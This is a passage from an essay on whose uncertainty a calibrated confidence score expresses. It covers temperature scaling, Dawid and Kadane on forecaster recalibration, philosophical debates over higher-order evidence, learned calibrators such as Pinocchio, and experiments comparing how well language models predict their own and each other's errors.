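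Berta and colleagues also say that temperature scaling leaves refinement unchanged. This is correct for the full list of option probabilities, since anyone who knows $T$ can recover the original list by undoing the division. But the pharmacist sees only the top probability, and nobody could recover the raw score or the original order from that number alone.

How often the order changes in practice is less clear. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that two questions swap places exactly when the temperature crosses a value where their sums $\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}$ are equal. They argue that this affects very few inputs, because the sums are equal only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't seem to follow, since the fitted temperature only has to lie beyond the crossing point, as 4 lies beyond 1.15, for the order to change. Their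 experiments do support a small effect, though. For three image classifiers, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed how well the scores identified answers to withhold.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, a 2023 comparison of 523 image classifiers, found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC. A single constant fitted to the record of past mistakes can thus improve the ordering of confidence scores as well as their scale. The proposal is a good approximation for temperature scaling, but the ordering doesn't come purely from the model.

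### Is a constant correction just a change of units?

Someone might reply that dividing by a constant changes too little to raise the question of whose uncertainty the result is. A thermometer reading of 68 degrees Fahrenheit is the same temperature as 20 degrees Celsius, and nobody would say that the Celsius figure belongs to the conversion formula. On this view, 0.97 and 0.70 describe the same internal state, and the calibrator only converts one number into the other.

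A simple mathematical model gives this view some support. Berta and colleagues analyse a classifier that uses a list of weights to separate two bell-shaped clouds of data. The direction of the weights determines how well the classifier discriminates, and their overall size determines how confident it is. Rescaling the weights is equivalent to applying a temperature, and a suitable rescaling removes all the calibration error without changing discrimination. Everything this classifier has learned about telling the clouds apart is in the direction of the weights, so their size can look like an arbitrary choice of units.

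The analogy fails because the two constants come from different sources. The formula for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't depend on the thermometer's errors, so if a thermometer reads too high, the converted reading will be too high as well. Correcting the error requires comparison with a trusted instrument. Fitting a temperature is a similar comparison, between the model's confidence and the correct answers. The pharmacist's logits therefore needed a constant of 2.35, 1.39 or 4.16, depending on how often the model had been right.

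The right correction for a language model can also vary greatly with the questions, whereas a unit conversion is the same whatever the thermometer is measuring. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) asked GPT-4o to state its confidence with each answer. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the model got 35% right and had an ECE of 0.45. On the easier TriviaQA, it got 90% right and had an ECE of 0.07. A correction strong enough for SimpleQA would probably make calibration on TriviaQA worse.

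A defender of the analogy can answer that the record only shows which units the model's scores were already in. Someone who finds an unmarked thermometer would also have to test it against known temperatures before they could read it, but the readings would still be the thermometer's. This argument is better, and it would succeed if a raw score of 0.97 had no meaning of its own.

But token probabilities already have a defined scale, because developers train language models to lower log loss at a temperature of 1, which rewards them for assigning 0.97 to tokens that turn out to be right 97% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro note that language models are fairly well calibrated after this initial training, and that later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning disturb the calibration. For image classifiers, Guo and colleagues suggest that overconfidence arises because a network that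 already gets nearly all its training examples right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. That confidence is justified on the training examples but not on new ones, so it is an error rather than a different notation for the same uncertainty.

Another problem with the unit view is that it implies no model could be overconfident by a constant factor. It treats every error that a constant can fix as a difference in units, so a model that seemed overconfident in this way would just be writing 0.70 as, say, 0.97. To distinguish such a model from one that is really too sure, a researcher would need to know what the model does at that score, such as how often it checks an answer before giving it. The labelled answers used to fit the temperature don't contain that information.

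## Is a forecaster's corrected probability still the forecaster's?

Weather forecasters, doctors and economists gave miscalibrated probabilities long before language models did, and statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about what to do with those probabilities. The issue is clearer with people because few doubt that a forecaster has degrees of belief. The question is whether the corrected probability is one of them.

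### The listener's number

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. A farmer has recorded this forecaster's past predictions and found that it rained only 20% of the time when the forecaster said 30%, so the farmer plans for a 20% chance. Statisticians call the farmer's task the expert problem, which is how someone who knows little about a subject should form a probability after hearing an expert's. Morris wrote about it in 1974, and Lindley, Tversky and Brown in 1979.

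A Bayesian listener can treat the expert's statement as an observation, much like a falling barometer:

$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{“30\%”}) = \frac{P(\text{“30\%”}\mid\text{rain})\,P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{“30\%”})}$$

Suppose it rains on 250 of every 1,000 days in the farmer's district. The forecaster says "30%" on 40 of those wet days and on 160 of the 750 dry ones. Rain follows 40 of the 200 statements, so the farmer's probability of rain after hearing "30%" is 0.20. The forecaster still thinks the chance is 30% and may never hear of the farmer's record. The 0.20 is the farmer's probability, even though some of the information in it came from the forecaster.

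Another listener could reach a different probability from the same forecast. Suppose a second farmer lives where it rains on half of all days, and the forecaster there also says "30%" on 16% of wet days and about 21% of dry ones. On hearing "30%", the second farmer should put the probability of rain at 0.43. Simon French suggested in *Calibration and the Expert Problem* (1986) that nobody can usefully define calibration without reference to the person who will use the forecast, and the difference between the two farmers is one reason to agree.

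In practice, the users of a forecast or their advisers usually correct it without the forecaster's involvement, according to Han and Budescu (2022) in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. They studied forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment that economists gave the European Central Bank between 2001 and 2017. The panel of economists kept changing, so Han and Budescu couldn't fit a correction to each person and instead derived one from the panel's earlier forecasts. The better of their two methods improved 79% of forecasts for the current year, but for longer horizons the corrections mostly made accuracy worse. An economist's probability could thus go up or down because of mistakes that other economists had made.

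### Can forecasters correct themselves?

Dawid argued in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a perfectly consistent forecaster can't start saying 20% too after seeing the farmer's record, though it seems natural to do so.

Dawid's forecaster gives a probability $p_i$ of rain for each day $i$ on the evening before, knowing everything that has happened so far, including which earlier forecasts came true. The forecaster is coherent in all their probabilities, including those for what they would think after any possible run of weather. Let $y_i$ be 1 if it rains on day $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Now choose any endless series of days without looking ahead, such as all the days with a forecast close to 0.3. Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign a probability of 1 to the claim that, over the first $k$ of these days,

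$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i - p_i) \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \text{ grows.}$$

Coherent forecasters are certain that they will turn out to be calibrated. When they say 0.3, they expect the error $y_i - 0.3$ to be zero on average, given everything they know that evening, including their earlier errors. From their point of view, the errors therefore have no predictable direction, and such errors average out over many days.

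Suppose that each evening the forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's high is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. After 100 days, the high has exceeded it 80 times. Anyone else would conclude that the forecaster guesses too low. But according to the forecaster's own probabilities, each day was like an independent toss of a fair coin, and the chance of 80 or more heads was less than one in a billion. A coherent forecaster can only attribute the record to extremely bad luck, which has no bearing on day 101.

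Dawid also asks how one person can assign two probabilities to the same event, as a forecaster seems to do when they say "my probability is 30%, or 20% after correction". Someone who answers a hundred questions in one sitting and then sees the results can explain that they reached 30% before looking at their record and 20% afterwards. A daily forecaster can't give this explanation, because they had already seen their record when they said 30%.

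Forecasters cannot guarantee that they will never become miscalibrated, even if they take their record into account. Dawid suspected this, and Oakes proved it in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). His proof uses weather that depends on the forecast. For example, if it rains on 80% of days when the forecast is 50% or lower, and on 20% of days when the forecast is higher, no forecast will match how often it rains.

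Dawid took the theorem as a reason to doubt that coherence is always rational, because no sensible forecaster is certain of being calibrated. On Dawid's view, forecasters should treat their own probabilities as they would a statistical system's, using them while they work and correcting or replacing them when they fail, even though this is "intrinsically incoherent". A forecaster who does this treats their own opinion much as the farmer does. They may sincerely come to believe 20%, but they can't get there from 30% by the ordinary rules of learning from evidence.

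In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane replied that the theorem is harmless. Dawid's forecaster has already decided how to respond to every possible record and every future discovery in meteorology, which no human could do. Anyone who had done it would have no reason to change their mind later. This weakens Dawid's objection for real people. A working forecaster who says 30% has rarely thought through what their past errors imply, so the corrected 20% may be their first opinion that takes the record into account.

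### Why a fixed correction can't work

Three decades later, Kadane returned to the subject with the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. In *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (2013), they consider people who replace each of their probabilities with the corresponding frequency on their own calibration curve. They prove that if the original probabilities $p$ and the corrected versions $f(p)$ both obey the laws of probability, $f(p)$ must equal $p$. They mention several earlier versions of this result, including one in Seidenfeld's *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985).

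1. Take $n$ possibilities, exactly one of which is true, that the forecaster considers equally likely. The original numbers obey the probability laws, so each possibility has probability $1/n$.
2. The correction depends only on the number, so every $1/n$ becomes $f(1/n)$.
3. The corrected numbers must also add up to 1. So $n f(1/n) = 1$, and $f(1/n) = 1/n$.
4. Now consider the event that one of the first $k$ possibilities is true. Its original probability is $k/n$, so its corrected probability is $f(k/n)$.
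5. By the probability laws, this must equal the sum of the $k$ corrected probabilities. So $f(k/n) = k \times 1/n = k/n$.

The argument works for any $n$, provided the forecaster can think of $n$ equally likely possibilities. Anyone with a smooth spread of expectations about tomorrow's temperature can do this by dividing the temperature range into $n$ equally likely bands. The correction must therefore leave every fraction between 0 and 1 unchanged.

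To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose a language model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, and its record shows that options scored 0.25 have been right 15% of the time. A calibrator that replaces each 0.25 with 0.15 produces four numbers that add up to 0.6, although one of the options must be right. The record may still be accurate, because it could come mostly from questions on which the model gave its favourite 0.70 and a rival 0.25, and such rivals may rarely be right. But when all four options score 0.25, exactly one of them is right, regardless of the model's accuracy. The yes/no probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 stopped adding up to 1 for the same reason when they were corrected separately.

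Kadane and Fischhoff conclude that if a fixed correction turns someone's numbers into proper probabilities, the originals were only responses on a scale that looks like probability. A rule such as "when this person says 80%, treat it as 70%" could still be useful, but they doubt it would hold for long, because the numbers people give also depend on how they are asked. People tend to be overconfident on hard quizzes, where they get about 60% of the answers right, and underconfident on easy ones, where they get about 80% right. One explanation is that they expect to get about 70% right and stay close to that figure. A correction fitted to hard quizzes would lower people's confidence on easy quizzes, when it should raise it. Kadane and Fischhoff would rather give forecasters prompt feedback and a reason to be candid, so that they produce better numbers themselves.

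Their result makes it hard to attribute probabilities corrected this way to the forecaster. If the forecaster's original probabilities were coherent beliefs, no consistent person could hold all the corrected ones. If the originals were only responses on a scale, correcting them neither overrides nor uncovers a belief.

### How temperature scaling escapes, and at what price

The proof assumes that the correction depends only on the stated probability. Kadane and Fischhoff give examples where a sensible correction uses more information. If a forecaster predicts rain too often, a listener can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the 20% chance of a dry day to 30%, but can't lower every 80% to 70% regardless of what it refers to. Similarly, someone might give a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing a city's population. If their ranges are usually too narrow, the probability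 that the population is inside the range should go down and the probability that it is outside should go up, although both started at 50%.

Temperature scaling avoids incoherence in a similar way, because it corrects all the options together. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and divides it by the sum of the square roots. If a model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the square roots are about 0.707, 0.5 and 0.5, and the corrected probabilities are about 0.414, 0.293 and 0.293, which add up to 1. But "A" and "B or C" both had a probability of 0.5 before the correction, and now "A" has 0.414 while "B or C" has 0.586.

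The price is that the corrected number depends on how someone has divided up the alternatives. Suppose the model's raw probability for A is always 0.5, and only the list of other options changes:

| Options | Raw probabilities | Corrected probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| A, not A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 |
| A, B, C | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.414 |
| A, B, and two versions of C | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.369 |

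An exam writer could lower the corrected score for A just by listing coated and uncoated tablets separately. If the corrected score were the model's own degree of belief, that change would make the model less sure of A, even though its raw probability for A hadn't changed.

Han and Budescu keep the numbers coherent by another method. The economists in their data assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation. Correcting each range separately would have left totals other than 1, so Han and Budescu corrected the cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance that inflation would fall below each threshold. They work through the following case, from early 2001:

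| Inflation | Economist's probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.5% | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 1.5–2.0% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 2.0–2.5% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 2.5–3.0% or higher | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The economist thought inflation would most likely be between 1.5% and 2%, but the corrected numbers favour the next range up. Han and Budescu set the strength of this correction knowing that inflation had turned out to be 2.35%, so the example only illustrates the method. Still, a correction can obey the laws of probability and contradict the forecaster about what is most likely to happen, so it would be odd to call the corrected numbers the economist's opinion.

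### Treating oneself as a thermometer

In the cases so far, someone else has applied the correction, or the forecaster has applied it by formula. Philosophers have looked more closely at forecasters who change their minds after learning that they are unreliable. In *Respecting All The Evidence* (2015), Sliwa and Horowitz describe Anton, an anaesthetist who has to choose between doses A and B. After studying the medical evidence, he is highly confident that B is right. Then the hospital's chef confesses to putting mind-altering mushrooms in his food and tells him that doctors in this condition prescribe the right dose only 60% of the time. Many philosophers think that Anton's confidence in B should fall to 0.6.

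Roger White compared such cases to reading a thermometer. People trust a thermometer as much as they expect it to be accurate, and a person's judgment is also a kind of instrument that tends to be right to some degree. In 2009 White discussed, without fully endorsing, the rule that your credence in a conclusion should match how reliable you would have expected yourself to be beforehand. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, calls views of this kind calibrationism.

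Under White's rule, Anton is both the expert and the listener. He notes that he has concluded "B" and asks how often such conclusions are right. To answer fairly, he has to set aside the reasoning that led him to B. Schoenfield shows why with a cocky pilot who is warned by ground control that, at this altitude, lack of oxygen makes people get their fuel calculations wrong half the time. The pilot replies that there is enough fuel and he concluded that there is enough, so this must be one of the times he got it right.

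White's rule uses only the conclusion, which discards a lot of information. If Anton went by the 60% figure alone, he would be 0.6 confident in every dose he chose that day, whether the evidence for it was overwhelming or slight. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, sets out a model that treats a person's first credence as the thermometer reading. The person then sets their reasoning aside and asks how likely the conclusion is, given that someone in their condition became this confident in it.

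Christensen points out that a single figure for reliability isn't enough. A thermometer might read too high in direct sunlight and too low in the cold, and people's errors can also vary with the circumstances. Suppose a forecaster reaches a 0.6 probability of rain, then learns that wishful thinking often distorts their forecasts, and remembers that they are planning a picnic. They should become more confident of rain. The Kadane and Fischhoff result doesn't rule out this correction, because the correction depends on the event and the circumstances as well as the original probability.

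The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* presents a mathematical version by Sherrilyn Roush. Suppose a person has credence $x$ in a claim $q$. They also learn that when they have credence $x$ in $q$, the objective probability of $q$ is $y$. Writing $PR$ for objective probability, their new credence should be

$$P_{\text{new}}(q) = P_{\text{old}}\big(q \mid P_{\text{old}}(q)=x \text{ and } PR(q \mid P_{\text{old}}(q)=x)=y\big) = y$$

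Roush derives this from the ordinary Bayesian rule for learning from evidence and the principle that credences should match known objective probabilities. The old credence, $x$, still determines which point on the person's calibration curve applies. The person never has two credences in $q$ at once, because $y$ replaces $x$.

One obstacle remains, and it resembles Dawid's. Coherent people who knew for certain what their credences were would have to approve of them, so they couldn't think that a credence of 0.97 should be 0.70. Roush's account requires at least slight uncertainty about what one's credence is or how reliable it is, which people surely have.

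### What if the first judgment was a mistake?

Sliwa and Horowitz raise a problem for White's rule by adding a colleague, Anna, to Anton's case. She studies the same evidence, which supports B, but reasons badly and concludes that A is right. The chef tells her the same story about the mushrooms. By White's rule, she should be 0.6 confident in A, and she would then be as rational as Anton is with 0.6 in B. Even without the mushrooms, if someone with a perfect record misreads evidence that supports rain to degree 0.8 and becomes 0.8 confident that it will stay dry, White's rule allows that confidence too.

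Sliwa and Horowitz therefore apply the reliability figure to whichever conclusion the evidence supports. Under their rule, Anton and Anna should both be 0.6 confident in B.

Schoenfield argues that calibrationists face a problem on either version of their view. If the figure applies to the person's own judgment, rationality is too easy to achieve, because in a great many cases anyone whose confidence matches their expected reliability counts as rational, however badly they have treated the evidence. If it applies to what the evidence supports, the view loses its motivation. Thinking of yourself as a thermometer explains why you might put 0.6 on what you concluded, but it is hard to see why it would lead you to put 0.6 on the opposite. *Epistemic Self-Doubt* adds that Anna couldn't follow the improved rule anyway, because she has misread the evidence and so doesn't know that she should assign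 0.6 to B.

The same goes for anyone who corrects Anna from outside, using only her track record. They can assign a probability of 0.6 to her answer, but they can't tell that it was wrong without studying the evidence themselves, which would amount to giving a second opinion. A correction based on a track record always adjusts the forecaster's own judgment, so it is easier to say that the result is partly the forecaster's, but it also keeps the forecaster's mistakes.

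### Keeping the original number

Other philosophers think Anton shouldn't change his confidence at all. In the story, the chef was mistaken and the mushrooms were ordinary porcini. Anton had reasoned correctly, and the evidence supports B as strongly as before. The news about the mushrooms concerns Anton rather than the patient, so a doctor elsewhere who had reached the same conclusion from the same records would have no reason to doubt it. On the steadfast view, which Thomas Kelly seemed to favour in 2005 for disagreements between equally competent people, Anton should stay confident both in B and that his evidence supports it. The drawback is that he would have to conclude that he is immune to the mushrooms and go ahead with the injection.

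A compromise called level-splitting lets Anton stay highly confident in B while being only 60% confident that his evidence supports B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* lists Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson among its defenders. Sliwa and Horowitz object that it would allow Anton to dismiss any doubt by reasoning alone. Suppose he chooses doses for ten patients and is highly confident each time. He would estimate that he got about ten out of ten right, when he had expected six. Without checking any of the doses, he could conclude that the mushrooms had no effect on him.

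*Higher-Order Evidence* also describes two attempts to accommodate both sides. Christensen holds that the demands of rationality conflict in cases like Anton's, so no response is fully rational, although lowering one's confidence is the best available. Schoenfield, in later work, distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you need to leave home at 10:30 but always run late, the best plan to follow is "leave at 10:30", and the best plan to make is "leave at 10:00". Sticking to what the evidence supports would be the best plan for someone who always carried it out, but people who expect to make mistakes do better by planning to correct for them. This is close to Dawid's advice to forecasters, and both awkwardly require people to manage their own judgment as though it were someone else's.

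### Believing the correction or only announcing it

These philosophers disagree about whether Anton should move to 0.6, but they can agree about whose credence it would be if he did. Suppose the chef's confession leaves Anton 60% sure of B, so that he orders another test before injecting anything and can explain why. Then the 0.6 is his own in scale, use and access. Its source is mixed, since the 60% came from the chef, but that hardly counts against it, because most of what Anton believes about anaesthetics also came from other people.

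For a calibrationist, a correction becomes your own when you accept the record as evidence about yourself and change your mind because of it. Dawid can agree, but would add that you have replaced your old system of beliefs rather than updated it. On the steadfast view, someone who reasoned well and then adopted the correction would have a credence that was their own but badly supported. A level-splitter can attribute both numbers to Anton at once, because they are credences in different claims. He is nearly certain that B is the right dose and 60% sure that his evidence supports it.

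None of these views makes the farmer's 0.20 the forecaster's, since the forecaster has never heard of it. Saying "20%" wouldn't be enough to make it theirs either. Dawid mentions forecasters who, to look better calibrated, quote probabilities they don't believe. A forecaster who says "20%" but still believes 30% would want to buy a 25-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, because they would expect to gain 5 cents. One who has come to believe 20% would turn it down.

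## Whose knowledge does a learned calibrator carry?

Unlike a correction based on a track record, which ignores the patient, a learned calibrator can in principle distinguish Anna's wrong dose from Anton's right one, because it uses the question, the answer or both. It can therefore be much better than rescaling at identifying errors, but the pharmacist's 0.70 could then rest on knowledge that the answering model never had.

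### How engineers train one

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained calibrators for a range of open-weight models. Their procedure is typical:

1. The target model, whose answers need a score, responds to thousands of questions with known answers. Many of these came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.
2. A judge model compares each response with the official answer and marks it right or wrong.
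3. Each marked response becomes a training example, made up of the question, the target's name, its response, and a request to say whether the response is correct, followed by "yes" or "no".
4. The researchers fine-tune a language model on about 10,000 of these examples, which raises the probability it gives to the right word.
5. For a new response, the probability of "yes" is the corrected confidence.

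Pinocchio, the calibrator that Hayes and colleagues built, works the same way. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 32,419 responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Pinocchio chooses between one token for "correct" and one for "incorrect", and its score is the softmax probability of "correct". If that token's logit is 0.85 higher than the other's, the score is 0.70. The pharmacist would see the same number as before, but it would come from Pinocchio's logits, not those of the model that answered.

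Training a learned calibrator minimises log loss on marked answers, as fitting a temperature does, but it adjusts millions of weights instead of one number, and the calibrator takes the text as input. If the target scored a question about drug doses and one about football both at 0.97, the calibrator might score them at 0.40 and 0.95. It can therefore reduce refinement error as well as calibration error.

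### What does the calibrator know?

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a calibrator could work, using the example of a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. Someone who speaks only English could record how often Alice makes mistakes in each language, then recognise which one she is speaking by its sound and look up her error rate. Or that person could learn the languages and notice the mistakes themselves.

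To test how much a calibrator can learn from the questions alone, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the target's answers in the training data with wrong answer options but kept the original marks, so only the questions could help predict the marks. This calibrator did about as well as a probe, but much worse than one trained on the real answers. Knowing which topics the target tends to get wrong was useful, but it didn't explain everything the calibrator trained on the real answers had learned.

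Xiao and colleagues divided the information more finely. They trained calibrators on the question alone, on the question and the chosen letter, and on the full response, and accuracy rose with each addition. For a calibrator trained on the records of eight models, adding the letter raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, which they attribute to the calibrator's own knowledge of the subject. The full response helped further because its phrasing also contains clues. The target's identity mattered less, since removing its name from the version that used the letter lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

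Pinocchio relies heavily on the response. Its AUROC fell only from 0.863 to 0.805 when Hayes and colleagues left the question blank. On 397 questions that some of the seven models got right and others got wrong, its AUROC was 0.726. A calibrator that based its scores only on the question's difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.5 here, because it would give every response to the same question the same score.

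It is less clear what Pinocchio picks up from the responses. Removing hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" made almost no difference. A version with only 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as the full one on text questions. A model that small is unlikely to know the answers to many questions that GPT-5.6 gets wrong, so it may be detecting subtler features of how right and wrong responses are written. The full version reached an AUROC of 0.958 on LiveBench, a mix of maths, coding and reasoning tasks, but only 0.671 on chemistry questions, which are closer to the pharmacist's.

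These kinds of information have different sources. The spreadsheet is about the target, but other people compiled it. Knowledge of pharmacology comes from the calibrator's own training. Clues in the wording come from the target, even if the target could not report them, much as a friend may hear doubt in your voice before you notice it. A single score can combine all three, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

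### The substitution test

Researchers can test for information that only the target has by training a copy of the target and a different model to predict the target's errors. Both are trained on the same set of the target's answers, graded as right or wrong. If the target has private information about its own knowledge, its copy should predict the errors more accurately.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind such comparisons. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now correctly report that they have a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore count a model's report as introspection only if it is more reliable than what an outsider could work out with equal or less computation.

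Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early version of the test on two models with the same design but different training text. They trained each model to predict, from trivia questions alone, which questions it and the other model could answer. Both models predicted the first model's success with an AUROC of 0.863. The second model predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.872, while the first model predicted the second's success with an AUROC of 0.846.

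Two years later, Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B predicted the errors of LLaMA-2 7B better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. They concluded that a strong model could estimate the uncertainty of many others, including commercial models whose internals are hidden.

Xiao and colleagues ran the test on larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, both with and without the target's response in view. They emphasise accuracy. Without the response, Llama predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time and Qwen predicted Llama's 78.2% of the time. But Llama got 78.3% of the questions right, so a predictor that always said "right" would have done just as well. AUROC is more informative:

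| Predictor | Target | AUROC from the question alone | AUROC with the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen is the better predictor of both models, so its success with its own answers could just reflect its general ability. Averaging the advantage of self-prediction over the two targets removes this effect. For the question alone, it gives

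$$\frac{(0.763 - 0.732) + (0.747 - 0.753)}{2} \approx 0.01$$

The same calculation for the two models that Kadavath and colleagues tested also gives about 0.01. This may reflect a little self-knowledge, but hardly enough to matter to someone choosing a calibrator.

When the response is shown, a model's average advantage in judging itself is about −0.02, so other models did better. Qwen was far better than Llama at spotting Llama's errors, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers. A model may also repeat its own mistake when it checks its work. In another of their experiments, which involved no training, the smaller Qwen3-8B predicted the success of four other models with AUROCs of 0.819 to 0.844, but its own with only 0.794. The version with the response is therefore a poor test of self-knowledge, because knowledge of the subject also improves the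 score.

In a summary, Hayes and colleagues report 0.88 for Pinocchio against 0.65 for the answering models' own confidence, although the lower figure matches a baseline that also uses response length. Pinocchio learned from tens of thousands of marked answers, whereas the answering models had no such training and gave a number when asked. The comparison is therefore not a substitution test, and the gap doesn't show that the answering models have less information than Pinocchio.

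Results on other kinds of self-prediction are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how each of them would respond to a changed prompt, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped observers predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

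### Twenty models, one scale of difficulty

Perhaps other models do well because the same questions are hard for different models. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, studied this with 20 models and six benchmarks covering facts, law, maths and scientific code. They trained no calibrators. Before each question, they asked the model for a yes-or-no prediction of whether it could answer correctly.

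Suppose all the models rank questions by difficulty in the same way, but some answer yes more readily than others. When two models disagree about whether they can answer a question, the yes should then nearly always come from the model that answers yes more readily. Moran and Whiting found roughly this pattern on factual questions. On a general-knowledge version of the SQuAD benchmark, a single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence, after allowing for how often each one answered yes. Other factual and legal benchmarks followed the pattern less closely, and the maths and coding results didn't fit the statistical model well.

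They then tested whether differences in confidence matched differences in performance. If Claude's confidence on a question is high and Gemini's is low, Claude should be more likely to get it right. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. The average over pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and 0.072 on MATH (competition problems). On every benchmark except MATH, even these small correlations disappeared among models of similar accuracy.

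The link on MATH came mostly from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then answered. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they are looking for a sense of one's abilities that doesn't depend on using them. Their definition is reasonable but stricter than the source sense of "own" requires, because a model that tries a problem and gets stuck has learned something about itself from its own work.

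For each benchmark, they also asked a typical model the same yes/no question 20 times and compared its share of "yes" answers with the average answer of all the models. The average predicted the model's own success better in six of seven comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the average had an AUROC of 0.750, against 0.622 for Haiku's own answers. This fits the idea of shared difficulty, but averaging many noisy judgments also cancels some of the noise, so the average could predict better even if each model had information about itself that the others lacked.

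### What yes and no leave out

Moran and Whiting chose yes/no questions because models from different companies use numerical scales differently. However, a model with 55% confidence and one with 99% confidence may both say yes. If the second then succeeds where the first fails, their difference in confidence was informative, but their recorded answers are identical. The main comparison also used one answer per question at a sampling temperature of zero, which hides how close the model was to answering differently.

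A larger problem is that a model's stated answer may leave out information the model has produced. Moran and Whiting trained a simple statistical classifier on features of the question and of the reasoning the model wrote before answering yes or no, such as counts of "maybe", "wait" and "guess". On LegalBench, the classifier predicted Gemini Flash's success with an AUROC of 0.788, while the model's own answers reached only 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Features of the question alone gave 0.662, so the reasoning features improved the prediction a good deal.

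In this case, being the source of information is different from having access to it. Gemini Flash's reasoning text contained information about whether it would succeed, but the model's final answer didn't reflect that information. An experiment that records only "yes" or "no" can show that models report little about their particular strengths, but not how much information about those strengths they have.

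### What follows when a stranger does equally well

If another model predicts the target model's errors as well as the target does, the calibrator's accuracy is no evidence that it uses information only the target has. Engineers can then build the calibrator from whichever model is cheapest or most accurate on the subject. The only part of the other model's score that would come from the target is what that model learned from the target's responses.

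The target may know its own weaknesses even if another model predicts its success equally well. An identical copy would always tie with the target, however much the target knew about itself. Real models aren't copies, but they overlap a lot. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size and found that pairs of them were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. If one of these models knew exactly which questions it would get right, it could use the same list to predict another model's success and be correct about 80% of the time. A model can therefore predict the target's success by using knowledge of itself, so its success doesn't prove that models lack self-knowledge.

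A tie also reveals less when the models differ little from one another. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. Even when the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. The other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did, with a correlation of 0.35. But on the evaluation of capability, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. A model with perfect self-knowledge would have had little chance to show it there. On some evaluations of how models follow rules while using tools, up to 97% of that variation was specific to the model, so a failure to predict it is stronger evidence of poor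 self-knowledge.

The substitution test also can't show where a particular score came from. It tests whether only the target has the information, while the source sense of "own" depends on which model's information went into the score. Suppose engineers build the pharmacist's calibrator by fine-tuning a copy of the answering model, and the copy already contains information about which dosing questions are hard. That information comes from the answering model's training, even if a stranger has learned the same thing independently. If the engineers build the calibrator from the stranger instead, the pharmacist might see the same 0.70, but it would be based on the stranger's knowledge.

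Most of these comparisons also depend on what a model can predict or say after reading some text. A network's activations can contain information that doesn't appear in its output. Ashuach and colleagues found a modest private signal in the activations on factual questions that one model got right and another got wrong.

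## Does a probe read the model's confidence or compute its own?

The company could train a probe on its model's activations to use information that is missing from the output, and show the probe's score, 0.70, next to the pharmacist's answer. Because this score comes from inside the network, it seems more like the model's own confidence than a score from a second model that has only read the text would. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly takes the strong performance of probes as a sign that models inherently have self-knowledge. But a probe can also do well on activations that contain no estimate of confidence, if it can compute one from other information in them.

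### How engineers build a correctness probe

At each layer, a network represents each token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B. A probe takes one such list, $h$, often from the last token of the question or of the answer. The standard design is logistic regression:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}, \qquad w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

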